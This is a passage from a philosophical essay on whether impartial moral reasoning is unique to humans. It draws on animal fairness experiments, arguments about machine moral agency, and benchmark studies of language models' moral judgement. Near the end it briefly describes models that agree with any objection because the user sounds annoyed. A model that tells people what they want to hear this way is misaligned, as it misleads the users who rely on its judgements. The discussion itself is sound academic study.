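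People also seem to become more impartial in different ways. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025) compared ordinary people with effective altruists, who try to give where it will do the most good, and "extraordinary" altruists, who have helped strangers at great personal sacrifice. Both groups of altruists reported more concern than ordinary people for outsiders, stigmatised people, villains and the more sentient animals. The extraordinary altruists cared about their friends and families as much as ordinary people did, but the effective altruists reported caring less about theirs. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 301 people in China and found that those who identified more with humanity distinguished less between close and distant people and reported more concern for people at the edges, such as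 refugees.

### Whether the capacity belongs to individuals or to cultures

Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning pushes people towards impartiality. Our ancestors cared about relatives and about those who returned favours. Once they could talk, they had to justify their conduct to the rest of the group, and nobody would be persuaded by "because it suits me". A justification that others can accept has to treat the speaker's interests as no more important than anyone else's in the group. Someone can then ask why the difference between members and outsiders should matter if the difference between me and my neighbour doesn't. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because it can take people further than they meant to go.

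In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Jonathan Haidt argues that we evolved to care about our groups, and that love within groups may be the most we can manage. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), think evolution left us more flexible. They suggest that people become hostile to outsiders when conditions resemble those in which outsiders brought disease or violence, and more inclusive when life is secure. People can also examine the rules they live by and change them. On this account, the abolition of slavery needed both good arguments and favourable conditions, and a frightened society could lose such gains even if no one had refuted the arguments.

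The survey by Cappelen and colleagues doesn't fit any of these accounts neatly. If education improves reasoning and reasoning leads to impartiality, graduates everywhere should be more impartial. They were in rich Western countries, but in poorer countries they were less impartial than other people. If security makes people impartial, people in richer countries should be more impartial than those in poorer ones, but they tended to be slightly less so. Ethiopians were the most generous to the more distant person, giving 46%, while people in China, India and Israel gave about 26%. People who had lived longer under democracy were more impartial, though this result depends on how the researchers corrected apparently reversed answers. These findings don't refute Singer, who was describing centuries of argument rather than the effect of a degree. But they do suggest that the conclusions people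 reach by reasoning depend heavily on the people around them.

Haidt's own theory allows for this, since he thinks people seldom argue themselves out of an intuition but that other people's arguments can change it by making them see a case differently. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), add that people are lenient with their own arguments and much stricter with other people's. Nadia kept her mistaken rule about friends until her brother questioned it, as these accounts would lead us to expect.

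In the early eighteenth century, for example, many prosperous Quakers in Pennsylvania owned slaves. John Woolman, a shopkeeper and tailor, spent years visiting slaveholders and asking how they could reconcile slaveholding with their faith. In 1776, four years after his death, the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting forbade its members to own slaves. Woolman could see the wrong for himself, but to change the practice he needed listeners who accepted that a fellow Quaker might fairly question how they lived.

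The capacity for impartial moral reasoning seems roughly like literacy, in that individuals exercise it themselves but hardly any would have developed it alone. Even the urge to punish people who break rules may be partly learned. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) accepts that adults, and children from about six, will give up something of their own to punish a cheat who has not harmed them, but disputes that this comes from a special inborn mechanism.

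### What other animals do

The primatologist Frans de Waal was a leading critic of the idea that morality separates humans from other animals, but he accepted something close to the uniqueness premise. In *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), he distinguished three levels of morality. The lowest consists of moral sentiments, such as empathy and the tendency to return favours. The second is social pressure, through which group members reward and punish each other in ways that make living together possible. The highest is judgement and reasoning about how anyone should behave, including people whose conduct doesn't affect us. De Waal saw a good deal of the lowest level in other primates and some social pressure among chimpanzees, but he found the highest level only in humans.

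There is good evidence that some animals respond to others' distress. In a 1964 experiment that de Waal discusses, rhesus monkeys could get food by pulling chains, one of which also gave another monkey an electric shock. After seeing this, one monkey stopped pulling for five days and another for twelve. They may have cared about the other monkey, or only found its reaction unbearable to watch. Neither explanation requires them to have thought that hurting it was wrong.

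Fairness would be closer to impartial reasoning, and the most famous evidence for it in animals comes from a 2003 experiment by Sarah Brosnan and de Waal. They tested five female capuchin monkeys in pairs, with each pair in adjacent cages exchanging tokens for food. When both monkeys received cucumber, they usually cooperated. When one received a grape for the same work, the other often refused to exchange her token or rejected her cucumber. According to *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* (2019), researchers later reported similar results in macaques, chimpanzees, tamarins and dogs.

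Other studies have had mixed results, which Ritov, Völter and colleagues list in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (2024). Thirteen capuchins in one later study reacted as the original five had, but seven in another and six in a third did not. Brosnan's own team found the effect in one group of 20 chimpanzees but not in another of 24. Juliane Bräuer and colleagues did not find it in five bonobos, six chimpanzees or four orangutans.

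With samples this small, it makes sense to combine the data. Ritov and colleagues obtained the original records from 23 studies, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. They examined whether a monkey, for example, might refuse cucumber because her neighbour has a grape, or because she has seen a grape and isn't getting it. To separate these explanations, many of the studies had included trials in which the experimenter showed the animal a better reward but gave it to nobody. Animals refused more often when a better reward was visible. Giving that reward to a partner had no statistically significant further effect, either overall or in chimpanzees or capuchins separately.

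The analysis covers only experiments in which an animal accepts or refuses an offer. It leaves out the studies of dogs, which have often reported positive results, and all 18 species were primates or birds. An animal might also object to unfairness in the wild but not in an experiment with food. Still, the best-known evidence for a sense of fairness in other animals now looks more like evidence of disappointment.

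Even a firm positive result would not have shown much impartiality. The capuchin objected to getting less than her neighbour, but an impartial capuchin would also object to getting more. Her protest didn't make things fairer either, because a capuchin who throws away her cucumber has nothing while her neighbour still has the grape. In the ultimatum game, the usual human experiment, a person who rejects a low offer leaves both players with nothing, as *Inequity aversion in dogs* explains.

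Punishment by bystanders is a better sign of concern for how others are treated, because the punisher has lost nothing. Katrin Riedl and colleagues tested chimpanzees for it in 2012. One chimpanzee could steal another's food, and a dominant chimpanzee could then collapse the thief's food tray. Dominant chimpanzees did this when their own food was stolen, but not when the victim was another chimpanzee, even a relative.

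*Human and nonhuman norms* (2024) notes that chimpanzees and pigtailed macaques have broken up fights without taking sides. Those that intervene are usually high-ranking animals, which gain from a stable group. In the largest observational study of bystander punishment among chimpanzees, bystanders intervened in 14 of 175 observations, according to *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*. *Third-party punishment-like behavior in a rat model* (2024) reports similar behavior in rats.

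Humans punish wrongs done to others long before they can reason about doing so. Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, showed eight-month-olds an animation in which one character attacked another. The infants could make a stone fall on a character by looking at that character. Across five experiments with 120 infants, they used this to punish the aggressor. An eight-month-old almost certainly hasn't asked what an impartial observer would want. If babies can punish wrongdoers without impartial reasoning, evidence that rats or chimpanzees punish wrongdoers wouldn't show that those animals reason impartially.

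### Concern without reflection

Korsgaard, who replied to de Waal in *Primates and Philosophers*, thinks that further discoveries about animal kindness would not change the main difference between humans and other animals. She accepts that animals act purposefully and that some may be aware of what they are trying to do. But she thinks a human can also be aware of *why* she is inclined to do it, and can ask whether that is a good enough reason. A chimpanzee who comforts the loser of a fight may be very kind, but Korsgaard doubts that he can wonder whether he ought to do it. She regards the ability to govern oneself by the answer as the essence of morality. Much of this is compatible with de Waal's view that moral reasoning grew out of older social emotions. Korsgaard can accept that history and still insist that it produced something new.

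In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), Mark Rowlands argues that an animal can be moved by moral concern without being able to reflect on it. An elephant who tries to lift a dying companion may be acting out of compassion, which Rowlands counts as a moral reason whether or not the elephant can examine it. He calls such an animal a moral subject, though he doesn't hold it responsible for what it does. He also questions why reflection should matter so much. Our reflections have causes too, and thinking about a motive doesn't automatically give us the control over it that philosophers often claim.

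That is a good objection to treating reflection as a source of special freedom, but reflection matters here because it lets a creature discover that its concern is misdirected. Compassion is usually strongest for whoever is nearby or familiar. Nadia can notice that she is giving her friend's taxi fare too much weight. As far as anyone knows, an elephant who cares only about her own herd cannot notice that she has left anyone out. Ord described humans as responsive to "moral reasons and moral argument". If Rowlands is right, some animals respond to simple moral reasons, and the capacity that would be lost with humanity is the response to argument.

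Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who has compared young children with great apes for decades, suggests in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016) that the difference began when early humans came to depend on hunting and gathering in partnership. A good partner had to understand that the two could swap roles, and that each role had the same standards whoever filled it. Each partner thus learned to see himself and the other as equivalent. Later, as groups grew and competed, those standards became norms for every member of the group. In one of the experiments behind this account, three-year-olds who had worked together to pull in rewards tended to share them equally, while working together had no such effect on chimpanzees.

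Seeing that you and your partner are interchangeable is a plausible beginning for impartial judgement. But Tomasello's account, which is partly speculative, explains only norms for members of the group. To include outsiders, somebody still had to ask Singer's question of why belonging to the group should matter.

### What only humans are known to do

The evidence that humans are unique is strongest for the ability to correct a moral judgement by argument. Chimpanzees can revise their beliefs. In experiments published by Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues in 2025, chimpanzees looking for food changed their choice of box when they got stronger evidence for the other one. But no other animal is known to have given another a reason for treating a third party differently, or to have changed its behaviour because of such a reason. This probably requires language, and no other species is known to have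 a language capable of it.

The abilities to judge from a standpoint that favours no one and to treat that judgement as a reason also appear to be uniquely human, but the case for this depends more on what researchers have failed to find. A chimpanzee who breaks up a fight without taking sides behaves impartially, but it is hard to design a test that would show what he thinks he is doing. Most of the experiments use food and test only a handful of captive animals. The uniqueness premise requires only that we know of no other species with these abilities, and the experiments justify that claim but not the claim that no such species exists.

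An animal that makes no impartial judgements can't be moved by one. But if de Waal and Rowlands are right, the kind of motivation involved isn't unique to humans, because other animals also act out of concern for others and sometimes give up food as a result.

Many humans lack some of these abilities too. The eight-month-olds who punished an aggressor couldn't have defended the punishment or changed their minds about it. A woman with advanced dementia may still comfort a crying visitor even though she can no longer follow an argument about whom to help. Some people with psychopathy seem instead to know what is wrong without caring about it. Maaike Cima and colleagues reported in 2010 that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did.

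The uniqueness premise is that only humans are known to have the capacity, not that all humans have it, so these cases don't refute it. But if some humans lack the capacity, it can't be what makes each human life matter. A baby matters because she has interests of her own, even though she can't yet reason about anyone else's, and the monkey who received the shocks matters for the same reason.

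## Whether machines could have the capacity

Good evidence that a single machine had all four abilities would refute the uniqueness premise. Suppose Nadia lets an AI assistant manage bookings for her car and tells it that friends come first. Her neighbour then asks for the car to get to dialysis. To have the capacity for impartial moral reasoning, the assistant would have to judge, without favouring anyone, that his treatment matters more than saving her friend a taxi fare. It would have to count this as a reason to send him the car, and not merely produce the answer that people usually give. The reason would have to affect what it did, perhaps by making it call Nadia and ask for an exception. Its judgement would also have to respond to good arguments, but not to bad ones or to a rewording of the question.

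To have the capacity, the assistant wouldn't have to behave well all the time. Humans often know what is right and do something else, and nobody concludes that they lack the capacity. The assistant also wouldn't have to be a moral patient, unless only beings with feelings can have the four abilities, which is the main point philosophers dispute.

### Rules and reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave two arguments that machines can't make moral judgements or act on them as people do. They were writing about weapons that choose their own targets, but neither argument depends on that. In the first, they claim that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of rules, because there will always be cases in which following the rules mechanically would be wrong. If a computer can only follow its programmers' rules, it can't exercise moral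 judgement. Véliz (2021) gives an example in *Moral zombies*. A programmer who wants a machine to avoid causing suffering might tell it never to make anyone cry. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children, so the programmer would have to add an exception, and another for the next unforeseen case.

This argument has lost most of its force. Engineers train a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, on an enormous amount of text, from which it picks up patterns that nobody has put into words. They don't write out what it should say about every crying child. The computer still follows exact instructions, but these are about multiplying numbers, not about vaccination. Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that if morality can't be reduced to a set of rules, this is a problem only for machines that work from one.

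The second argument is about motives. Imagine a soldier who enlists because he wants to kill people of a particular race, but who obeys the laws of war and shoots only legitimate targets. Most people would still be uneasy about sending him. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that an autonomous weapon would have a similar defect even if its decisions were as good as a human soldier's, because it wouldn't be making them for the right reasons. On one common view, acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire, while on another it requires an attitude of regarding something as counting in favour of the act. They hold that a machine meets neither requirement.

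*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* disputes their conclusion that using such weapons would therefore be wrong. The uniqueness premise depends only on the earlier step, that machines never act for moral reasons. If that is true, Nadia's assistant can send the car to the right person every time and still lack the second and third abilities.

Véliz gives a fuller argument for this step. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one, but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and apologise for its mistakes without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. Suppose it is standing on your foot, you ask it to move because it is hurting you, and it does. Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason you gave, since it has no idea what hurting is like. The values of a machine that feels nothing would be items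 on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. Véliz concludes that such a machine can't value anything, and that a being that values nothing can't act for moral reasons.

The argument relies on David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without an accompanying feeling. Véliz thinks we need only a general acquaintance with pleasure and pain, not experience of every kind. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour, for example, because he has been in some sort of pain himself. Véliz argues that greater intelligence couldn't replace this experience, and points to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments but feel no remorse and so, in her view, can't appreciate morality.

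Some of her other evidence is out of date. Véliz says that you can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and her examples include software that found poor people for expensive, low-quality colleges to advertise to. That software couldn't consider whether its work was wrong, but a chatbot will discuss the question at length and may change its answer when a user objects. Véliz could reply that the chatbot still doesn't feel the force of the objection, and improvements in software don't refute that part of her argument.

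She also worries that if we treat machines as moral agents, the people who build and sell them will escape blame for the harm they do. That is a good reason to keep holding companies responsible, but it isn't evidence about whether machines are moral agents. An employer can be to blame for what an employee does even though the employee is also a moral agent.

### Whether a moral agent has to feel anything

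Semler imagines a team that can give a robot any ability except consciousness, and argues that the robot could still be a moral agent. To make the case, Semler goes through four things that moral agency requires and checks whether any of them depends on feeling.

One requirement is intentional action, which involves beliefs and desires. Most of these have no particular feel. A woman flying to Zurich packs her passport partly because she believes Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher who wants a marker for the whiteboard needn't feel a longing for it. Another is having moral concepts. The robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like, and Semler thinks the rest is enough to work out what it ought to do.

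The robot would also have to respond to moral reasons, which means noticing what matters, counting it for or against an act, and deciding differently when the facts are different. If it was dividing money between two people and learned that one had stolen from the other, it would have to be able to change the division in response. Finally, it would need moral understanding, which Semler explains as the ability to follow an explanation of why something is wrong, to give one in its own words, and to apply it to similar cases. We can understand why an act is wrong even when we can't imagine the experience of the being it harms. For example, we understand why injuring an octopus is wrong without knowing what it is like to be an injured octopus.

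The octopus example supports Véliz's view at least as much. We may be able to care about an octopus's pain only because we have felt pain ourselves and suppose that its pain is bad in the same way. Semler concedes that the people in these examples are all conscious, that no existing being understands morality without being conscious, and that the claim is to that extent speculative. Semler means the argument to shift the burden of proof to anyone who thinks that a little experience of pain makes the difference. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, argues that the reasoning shared by most defenders of unconscious moral agents isn't sufficient to show that such agents could be responsible for what they do.

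Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, reaches a conclusion like Semler's with a different argument. Gudmunsen holds that a moral agent needs intentions, responsiveness to moral reasons, and autonomy, but not consciousness, because we are good at telling who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. An obvious objection is that we do know that other people are conscious. Gudmunsen therefore restricts the claim to nonhuman beings, since we don't know whether they are conscious. But this seems to weaken the argument, because no animal is known to be a moral agent, and so we have no record of correctly identifying moral agents that aren't human.

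Gudmunsen doesn't think machines qualify yet. The usual way to make a machine respond to moral reasons is to have it rely on people's moral judgement, but such a machine defers to them, much like a man who does whatever his priest tells him. Designing a machine's values tends to take away its autonomy in a similar way. Gudmunsen proposes letting artificial organisms evolve, so that any moral outlook they developed would be their own.

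People also get their first moral views from others, but we don't call them puppets, because they can later question those views, as Nadia did with her rule about friends. So much of what Gudmunsen means by autonomy may be the fourth ability, to correct a judgement by argument. Lu (2026) makes this explicit in *Meta-ethics and AI*. On Lu's account, a machine has an ethics of its own only if it works out moral principles for itself, intends to act on them, and revises them when it finds that they conflict. Adjusting its output because trainers rewarded some answers and penalised others doesn't count. Lu leaves open whether full moral responsibility would also require consciousness.

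Lu compares two game-playing programs. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching huge numbers of moves using rules people had written. AlphaGo learned the board game Go partly by itself and found strategies that professionals now study, so people say it had insight into the game. Lu thinks today's language models are like Deep Blue when it comes to morality, because they produce moral sentences by predicting the next word and can't work out which principles to follow. But AlphaGo only picked the move most likely to win, and Lu doesn't treat that as a reason to deny it insight. By the same standard, predicting words can't show that a model isn't reasoning.

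Both sides think that a moral agent has to act for moral reasons, and that doing so involves wanting something. They disagree about whether a want has to be felt. Suppose two assistants send Nadia's car to the neighbour and give the same explanation, but one feels concern for him and the other feels nothing. Semler would say that both acted for a moral reason, because a desire is whatever state combines with a belief to produce action. Véliz would say that only the one that felt concern did. Observing the assistants can't settle the disagreement, because they behave the same way.

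Semler's view of the second ability is easier to accept than the same view of the third. Counting the neighbour's need as a reason to send the car looks like a step in reasoning, and people often take such steps without emotion. Being moved to act is harder to separate from feeling, although a tired nurse who gets up for a patient at four in the morning may feel only the wish to stay in her chair. If Semler is right, a machine might be able to examine everyone's claims without feeling anything for anyone, unlike Rowlands's elephant, who may feel compassion but can't examine it.

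Neither view permanently settles the uniqueness premise. Véliz's argument would not rule out a machine that could feel, though she suspects that only beings with biological bodies can. Semler thinks that no machine built so far qualifies and that machines are still far from doing so. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler argues that even if unconscious moral agents did exist, people should keep certain decisions for themselves, because such agents would differ from us in moral status and in emotion. Whether they would be acceptable successors is a separate question.

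### How well current models judge

Many ordinary people prefer AI's moral advice even to the advice in the New York Times's Ethicist column, according to Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB Reporter, 2026). But advice can sound wise for many reasons. A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas, May and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives acceptable answers, as a student can by memorising the answers to an exam. It is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them acceptable.

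Most tests measure performance. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the papers concentrated on whether models agreed with human judgements about carefully prepared cases. Whoever wrote such a case has already left out most of what doesn't matter, so the model has less of the reasoning to do.

In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much this helps. They asked six language models to identify the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what else it would be useful to know. Members of the public then compared the answers in pairs but did not grade the verdicts. In the first experiment, 590 people judged answers to 12 cases from earlier research. None of the models did significantly worse than laypeople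 at any of the five tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did better at four of them.

For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 new cases, removed morally loaded words, and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did worse than laypeople at picking out what mattered, according to 586 new judges. The weakest was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score corresponds to winning about 41% of comparisons with a layperson's answer. No model was measurably better or worse than people at explaining the reasons and reaching a conclusion. These models could reason about a problem once someone had pointed it out, but some were bad at noticing it. Nadia's assistant would need to notice, because the neighbour might mention his dialysis only in passing while complaining about the taxi firms.

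Kilov and colleagues also collected answers to the new cases from professional philosophers, and the judges rated these no higher than the laypeople's. This makes it harder to say what it would prove if a model matched an ethicist. The philosophers may have no special skill with everyday dilemmas, or people without philosophical training may not recognise that skill. The researchers had chosen the best of several lay answers to each case, so the models' answers were compared with those of people who had made an effort.

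*MoReBench* (2025) instead used a standard set by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require the answer to mention a particular group of people who would be affected, or to explain why one consideration outweighs another. Fourteen AI models responded to half the dilemmas, and another model checked their responses against the criteria, looking mainly at the reasoning that came before the final answer. On average, the 14 models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Scores on weighing ranged from 27% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65% for the larger of two Qwen models. A model's scores in mathematics, science and coding didn't predict how well it would do.

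A score of 48% is better than it sounds. To check its method, *MoReBench* had two groups of experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases. These averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1 on the benchmark's overall scale, so the criteria didn't favour either conclusion, but even good human answers missed many of them. The models it tested and the newest ones that Kilov and colleagues tested are also from 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since.

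Models can also reason within more than one moral theory. On a separate set of 150 dilemmas, *MoReBench* specified which theory the models should use. The models met about 65% of the criteria on average when they reasoned as utilitarians, who add up everyone's good, and between 41% and 72% when they reasoned as followers of Scanlon. The best models could presumably have made a decent case both for leaving Jones under his equipment until the match ended and for getting him out at once.

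The evidence is best for the first ability. Given a written description, current models can produce a judgement that takes everyone's interests into account and defend it about as well as an ordinary person. Neither study measured impartiality itself, though. An AI has no children or neighbours to favour, so a better test would set a stranger's interests against those of its user, the company that made it, or the AI itself.

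### From judging to acting

It is much less clear whether models treat their judgements as reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, where a model may copy the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Its training text contains many examples of people explaining why they did the right thing. The written reasoning that MoReBench graded can't rule out such copying, especially since companies often release only a summary of that reasoning.

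Haas and colleagues propose tests that would help. According to UAB Reporter, they want researchers to use new cases that models can't have seen and change one detail at a time. A competent model's answers would change only when the detail matters morally. For example, a lie to one's wife is usually wrong, but usually not if it protects a surprise party, and whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday shouldn't matter. Existing models have sometimes failed badly at this, even giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or called for a short reply in their own words. People are inconsistent too, as the trolley and footbridge cases show, but few would reverse a moral view because the question's format changed.

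If a model passed such tests, Semler would have grounds to say that it treats moral considerations as reasons, but Véliz would still say that it doesn't. Better tests will therefore not settle the dispute over the second ability. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack moral competence if the term is reserved for agents with motivation, responsibility and concern for others. May also thinks that current systems lack it, but he says that future ones might have it.

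The third ability is to be moved by the judgement. What a model says may be a poor guide to what it will do. A model could call an act harmful whenever it was asked, and still do it when the occasion arose. This wouldn't prove that the model lacked the ability, though. Nadia would also have said that her neighbour needed the lift on the evening when she was too exhausted to leave the sofa. But we know from other evenings that her judgements sometimes do move her to act, and we know from our own lives what that is like. A model's good conduct might come from its moral judgement, or from a trained habit that would have produced the same conduct without any judgement.

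Anthropic hopes to close this gap. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its Claude models, a long description of the character it wants them to have. The company hopes that Claude will be good in practice, not just at moral theory, and will come to hold its values as its own. The constitution states these aims but doesn't show that training has achieved them. In it, Anthropic also asks Claude to give priority, for now, to not undermining human oversight, even where Claude's own moral reasoning favours doing so. This may well be wise, but it means Claude has been asked not to do some of the things that would most clearly show a machine acting on its own moral judgement. Researchers can measure whether a model's conduct matches its judgements, but they have no accepted way to tell whether the judgements cause the conduct, so the third ability can't yet be tested.

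Correcting a judgement in response to argument is the ability for which animals offer the least evidence. Machines offer more apparent evidence, but it is hard to interpret. If you tell a chatbot that it has forgotten the patients, it will usually agree and rewrite its answer, but it may do so because you sound annoyed. UAB Reporter mentions models' ability to guess what answer people want, and a model that agrees with every objection isn't being persuaded by the arguments. An experiment could test for persuasion by giving a model good and bad arguments with equal insistence and checking whether only the good ones change its answer. The experiments by Kilov and colleagues and MoReBench don't do this, because they grade a single answer to each case.

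The change would also have to last. When the Philadelphia Quakers accepted that slaveholding was wrong, they changed their rules and kept to them. A model that accepts an argument in one conversation may give its old answer in the next, unless it has some record of the exchange or its makers train it again. Training can make corrections permanent, but by Lu's standard a change that trainers impose isn't the machine's own. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests a middle way for military robots, which will sometimes make mistakes and so should be able to interpret blame and respond to it. A robot that worked out from a reprimand what it had overlooked, and looked for the same oversight elsewhere, would be correcting itself in something like the required sense, whether or not it felt hurt. Current models show part of the fourth ability in conversation, but researchers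 have yet to test properly whether the argument is what changes their answers.

No machine is yet known to have all four abilities, so the uniqueness premise survives, but it is less secure against machines than against animals. Chimpanzees give no sign of arguing about what they owe to strangers. Language models do so fluently every day, and we have no way to tell how much moral reasoning, if any, this involves. A machine might acquire the capacity through training on text, and we could fail to notice because the same training already makes it sound as if it reasons morally.

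## Whether the capacity is good in itself

Humans may be the only known beings with the capacity for impartial moral reasoning, but rarity doesn't make a thing good, since some diseases are rare too. The claim that the capacity is valuable needs a separate defence, and to show that it is good in itself, that defence can't simply be that moral reasoners help people.

### Having it, using it and using it well

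Nadia has the capacity even when she is asleep. She uses it when her neighbour phones and she weighs his need for a lift to dialysis against her friend's taxi fare. She uses it well if she sees that his need is greater and drives him for that reason. A landlord who works out what he owes his tenants and then cheats them uses some of the same abilities badly. A philosopher could think that only the good use has final value, or that even the unused capacity does.

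The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that a good character has value even while its owner is doing nothing. In his lecture *Moral Goodness*, he compares a selfish man and an unselfish man who are both asleep. He argues that they must already differ in some way, since otherwise nothing could explain why they behave differently after they wake up. He concludes that a brave man is brave even in his sleep, and that his bravery is good even then. By contrast, Shaver (2008), in *Sidgwick on Virtue*, explains that Sidgwick thought a disposition is good only because of the acts and feelings it produces. Shaver adds that we might admire someone who would feel sorrow at other people's pain even if she never met anyone in pain, but that many will see no value in a disposition that never has any effect.

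Ross's argument gives less support than it may seem to for the claim that the capacity is good in itself. Bravery is already an inclination to act well, but a person can have the capacity whether they are inclined to act well or badly, so a torturer has it in his sleep as much as Nadia does in hers.

Ross didn't think that right acts are good in themselves either. Orsi, in *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts*, quotes Ross's example of a man who pays a debt. The payment alone adds nothing to the value in the universe, and any value the act has in itself comes from the man's motive. If Nadia drives her neighbour only to be seen doing it, her act is useful to him, but on Ross's view it isn't good in itself. So using the capacity well requires being moved by the right considerations as well as reaching the right answer.

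### Kant's good will

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) starts with the most famous claim that moral goodness has a special kind of value. Kant writes that nothing in the world, or even outside it, is good without qualification except a good will, which is roughly a commitment to doing what is right because it is right. Intelligence, courage and self-control are usually good, but calmness makes a murderer more dangerous and, Kant thinks, also worse in our eyes. Even happiness isn't always good, since an impartial onlooker would take no pleasure in the unbroken prosperity of someone with no trace of a good will.

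Kant says that a good will keeps its whole value even if bad luck prevents it from achieving anything. Suppose Nadia sets out to drive her neighbour to his medical treatment, but her engine fails before she reaches his house. He misses the treatment, just as he would have if she had stayed at home. Most people would still say that her setting out was good. That judgement isn't based on results, so it is some evidence that a good will has final value.

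It is weaker evidence that a good will is good *without qualification*. Shaver reports Sidgwick's objection that the will to do what we take to be right isn't always the will we ought to have. An inquisitor who burns heretics because he sincerely believes that this saves souls seems to have such a will, and his sincerity makes him harder to stop. In a later book, Kant argued that an inquisitor acts without conscience, because he can't be certain that God wants him to kill anyone. On this view, a good will includes a readiness to doubt one's own conclusions, which is close to the ability to correct a judgement by argument.

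Kant writes that humanity has dignity, a worth that nothing could replace, in so far as it is *capable* of morality. This gives value to the capacity itself, even in people who misuse it, whereas his "good will" is a good use of the capacity. Kant uses the idea of dignity mainly to explain why we must never treat people merely as tools. It doesn't obviously imply that the world is better for containing people.

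### Ross's two worlds

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross asks readers to compare two worlds that contain the same amount of pleasure, one where everybody is virtuous and one where everybody is vicious. If pleasure were the only good, neither world would be better. Ross thinks we will all judge the virtuous world better, and that virtue must therefore be good in itself.

The comparison is harder to imagine than it sounds. Vicious people usually make each other miserable, so their world needs some advantage, such as a better climate and fewer diseases, to be as happy as the virtuous one. Readers who forget this may prefer the virtuous world because they assume its people are happier. We also have good practical reasons to want honest neighbours, and may have learned to admire honesty even where it does no good. These explanations weaken Ross's case but don't refute it, since usefulness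 also explains why we think pain is bad, as Kahane said about evolution.

Ross himself went much further and thought it likely that "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue" (quoted in Skelton, 2024, *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*). One of his arguments was that people often feel a duty to become morally better but rarely, if ever, feel a duty to get pleasure for themselves. Skelton replies that even if this were true, it wouldn't make virtue infinitely more valuable than pleasure, and that preventing a great deal of pain seems well worth a small sacrifice of virtue. Thomas Hurka similarly objects in *Value Theory* (2014) that if virtue had infinite value, a virtuous person in unremitting agony would have an overwhelmingly good life.

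The comparison between the two worlds supports only the much more modest claim that virtue can break a tie between otherwise equal worlds. It also doesn't isolate the value of the capacity for impartial moral reasoning, because people in both worlds have that capacity and differ in how they use it, at least if the vicious people are ordinary adults who know better.

### Hurka's theory of virtue

Hurka explains why virtue might be good in itself, and why it can't be as good as Ross thought. His theory starts with a list of things that are good or evil to begin with. For illustration, Hurka (2010), in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, uses pleasure and knowledge as the goods, and pain and false belief as the evils. He then adds four rules about attitudes to them:

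- Loving something good for itself is good.
- Hating something good for itself is evil.
- Loving something evil for itself is evil.
- Hating something evil for itself is good.

Loving a thing means wanting it, pursuing it or taking pleasure in it, and hating a thing means wanting to be rid of it, trying to prevent it or feeling pained by it. Compassion is good because it is hatred of someone's pain, and malice is evil because it is love of it. The theory is recursive, meaning its rules also apply to their own results. If Nadia's concern for her neighbour is good, then her brother's pleasure in her concern is good too, and so is her mother's pleasure in her brother's.

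Hurka adds a limit he calls the comparative principle. As Um (2023) states it, an attitude is always less good or evil than the thing it is directed at. Hurka's reason is that compassion can't make up for the pain it responds to. If it could, a world in which someone suffers and someone else feels sorry for him would be better than a world with no suffering.

Suppose that the neighbour's dialysis is worth 10 and Nadia's concern that he should get it is worth 4. If she drives him there, the total is 14. If her engine fails and he misses it, the 4 remains, which fits the judgement that her setting out was still good. Suppose instead that he is in pain and the pain is worth −10. Her compassion brings the total to −6, which is better than if nobody cared but worse than if he had never been in pain.

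The brother's pleasure in Nadia's concern has to be worth less than 4. If every attitude is worth 40% of its object, his is worth 1.6, their mother's is worth 0.64, and so on. However long the chain is, the attitudes never add up to more than about 6.7, so together they are never worth more than the original benefit. If attitudes were worth more than half as much as their objects, a long enough chain of them would be worth more than the benefit.

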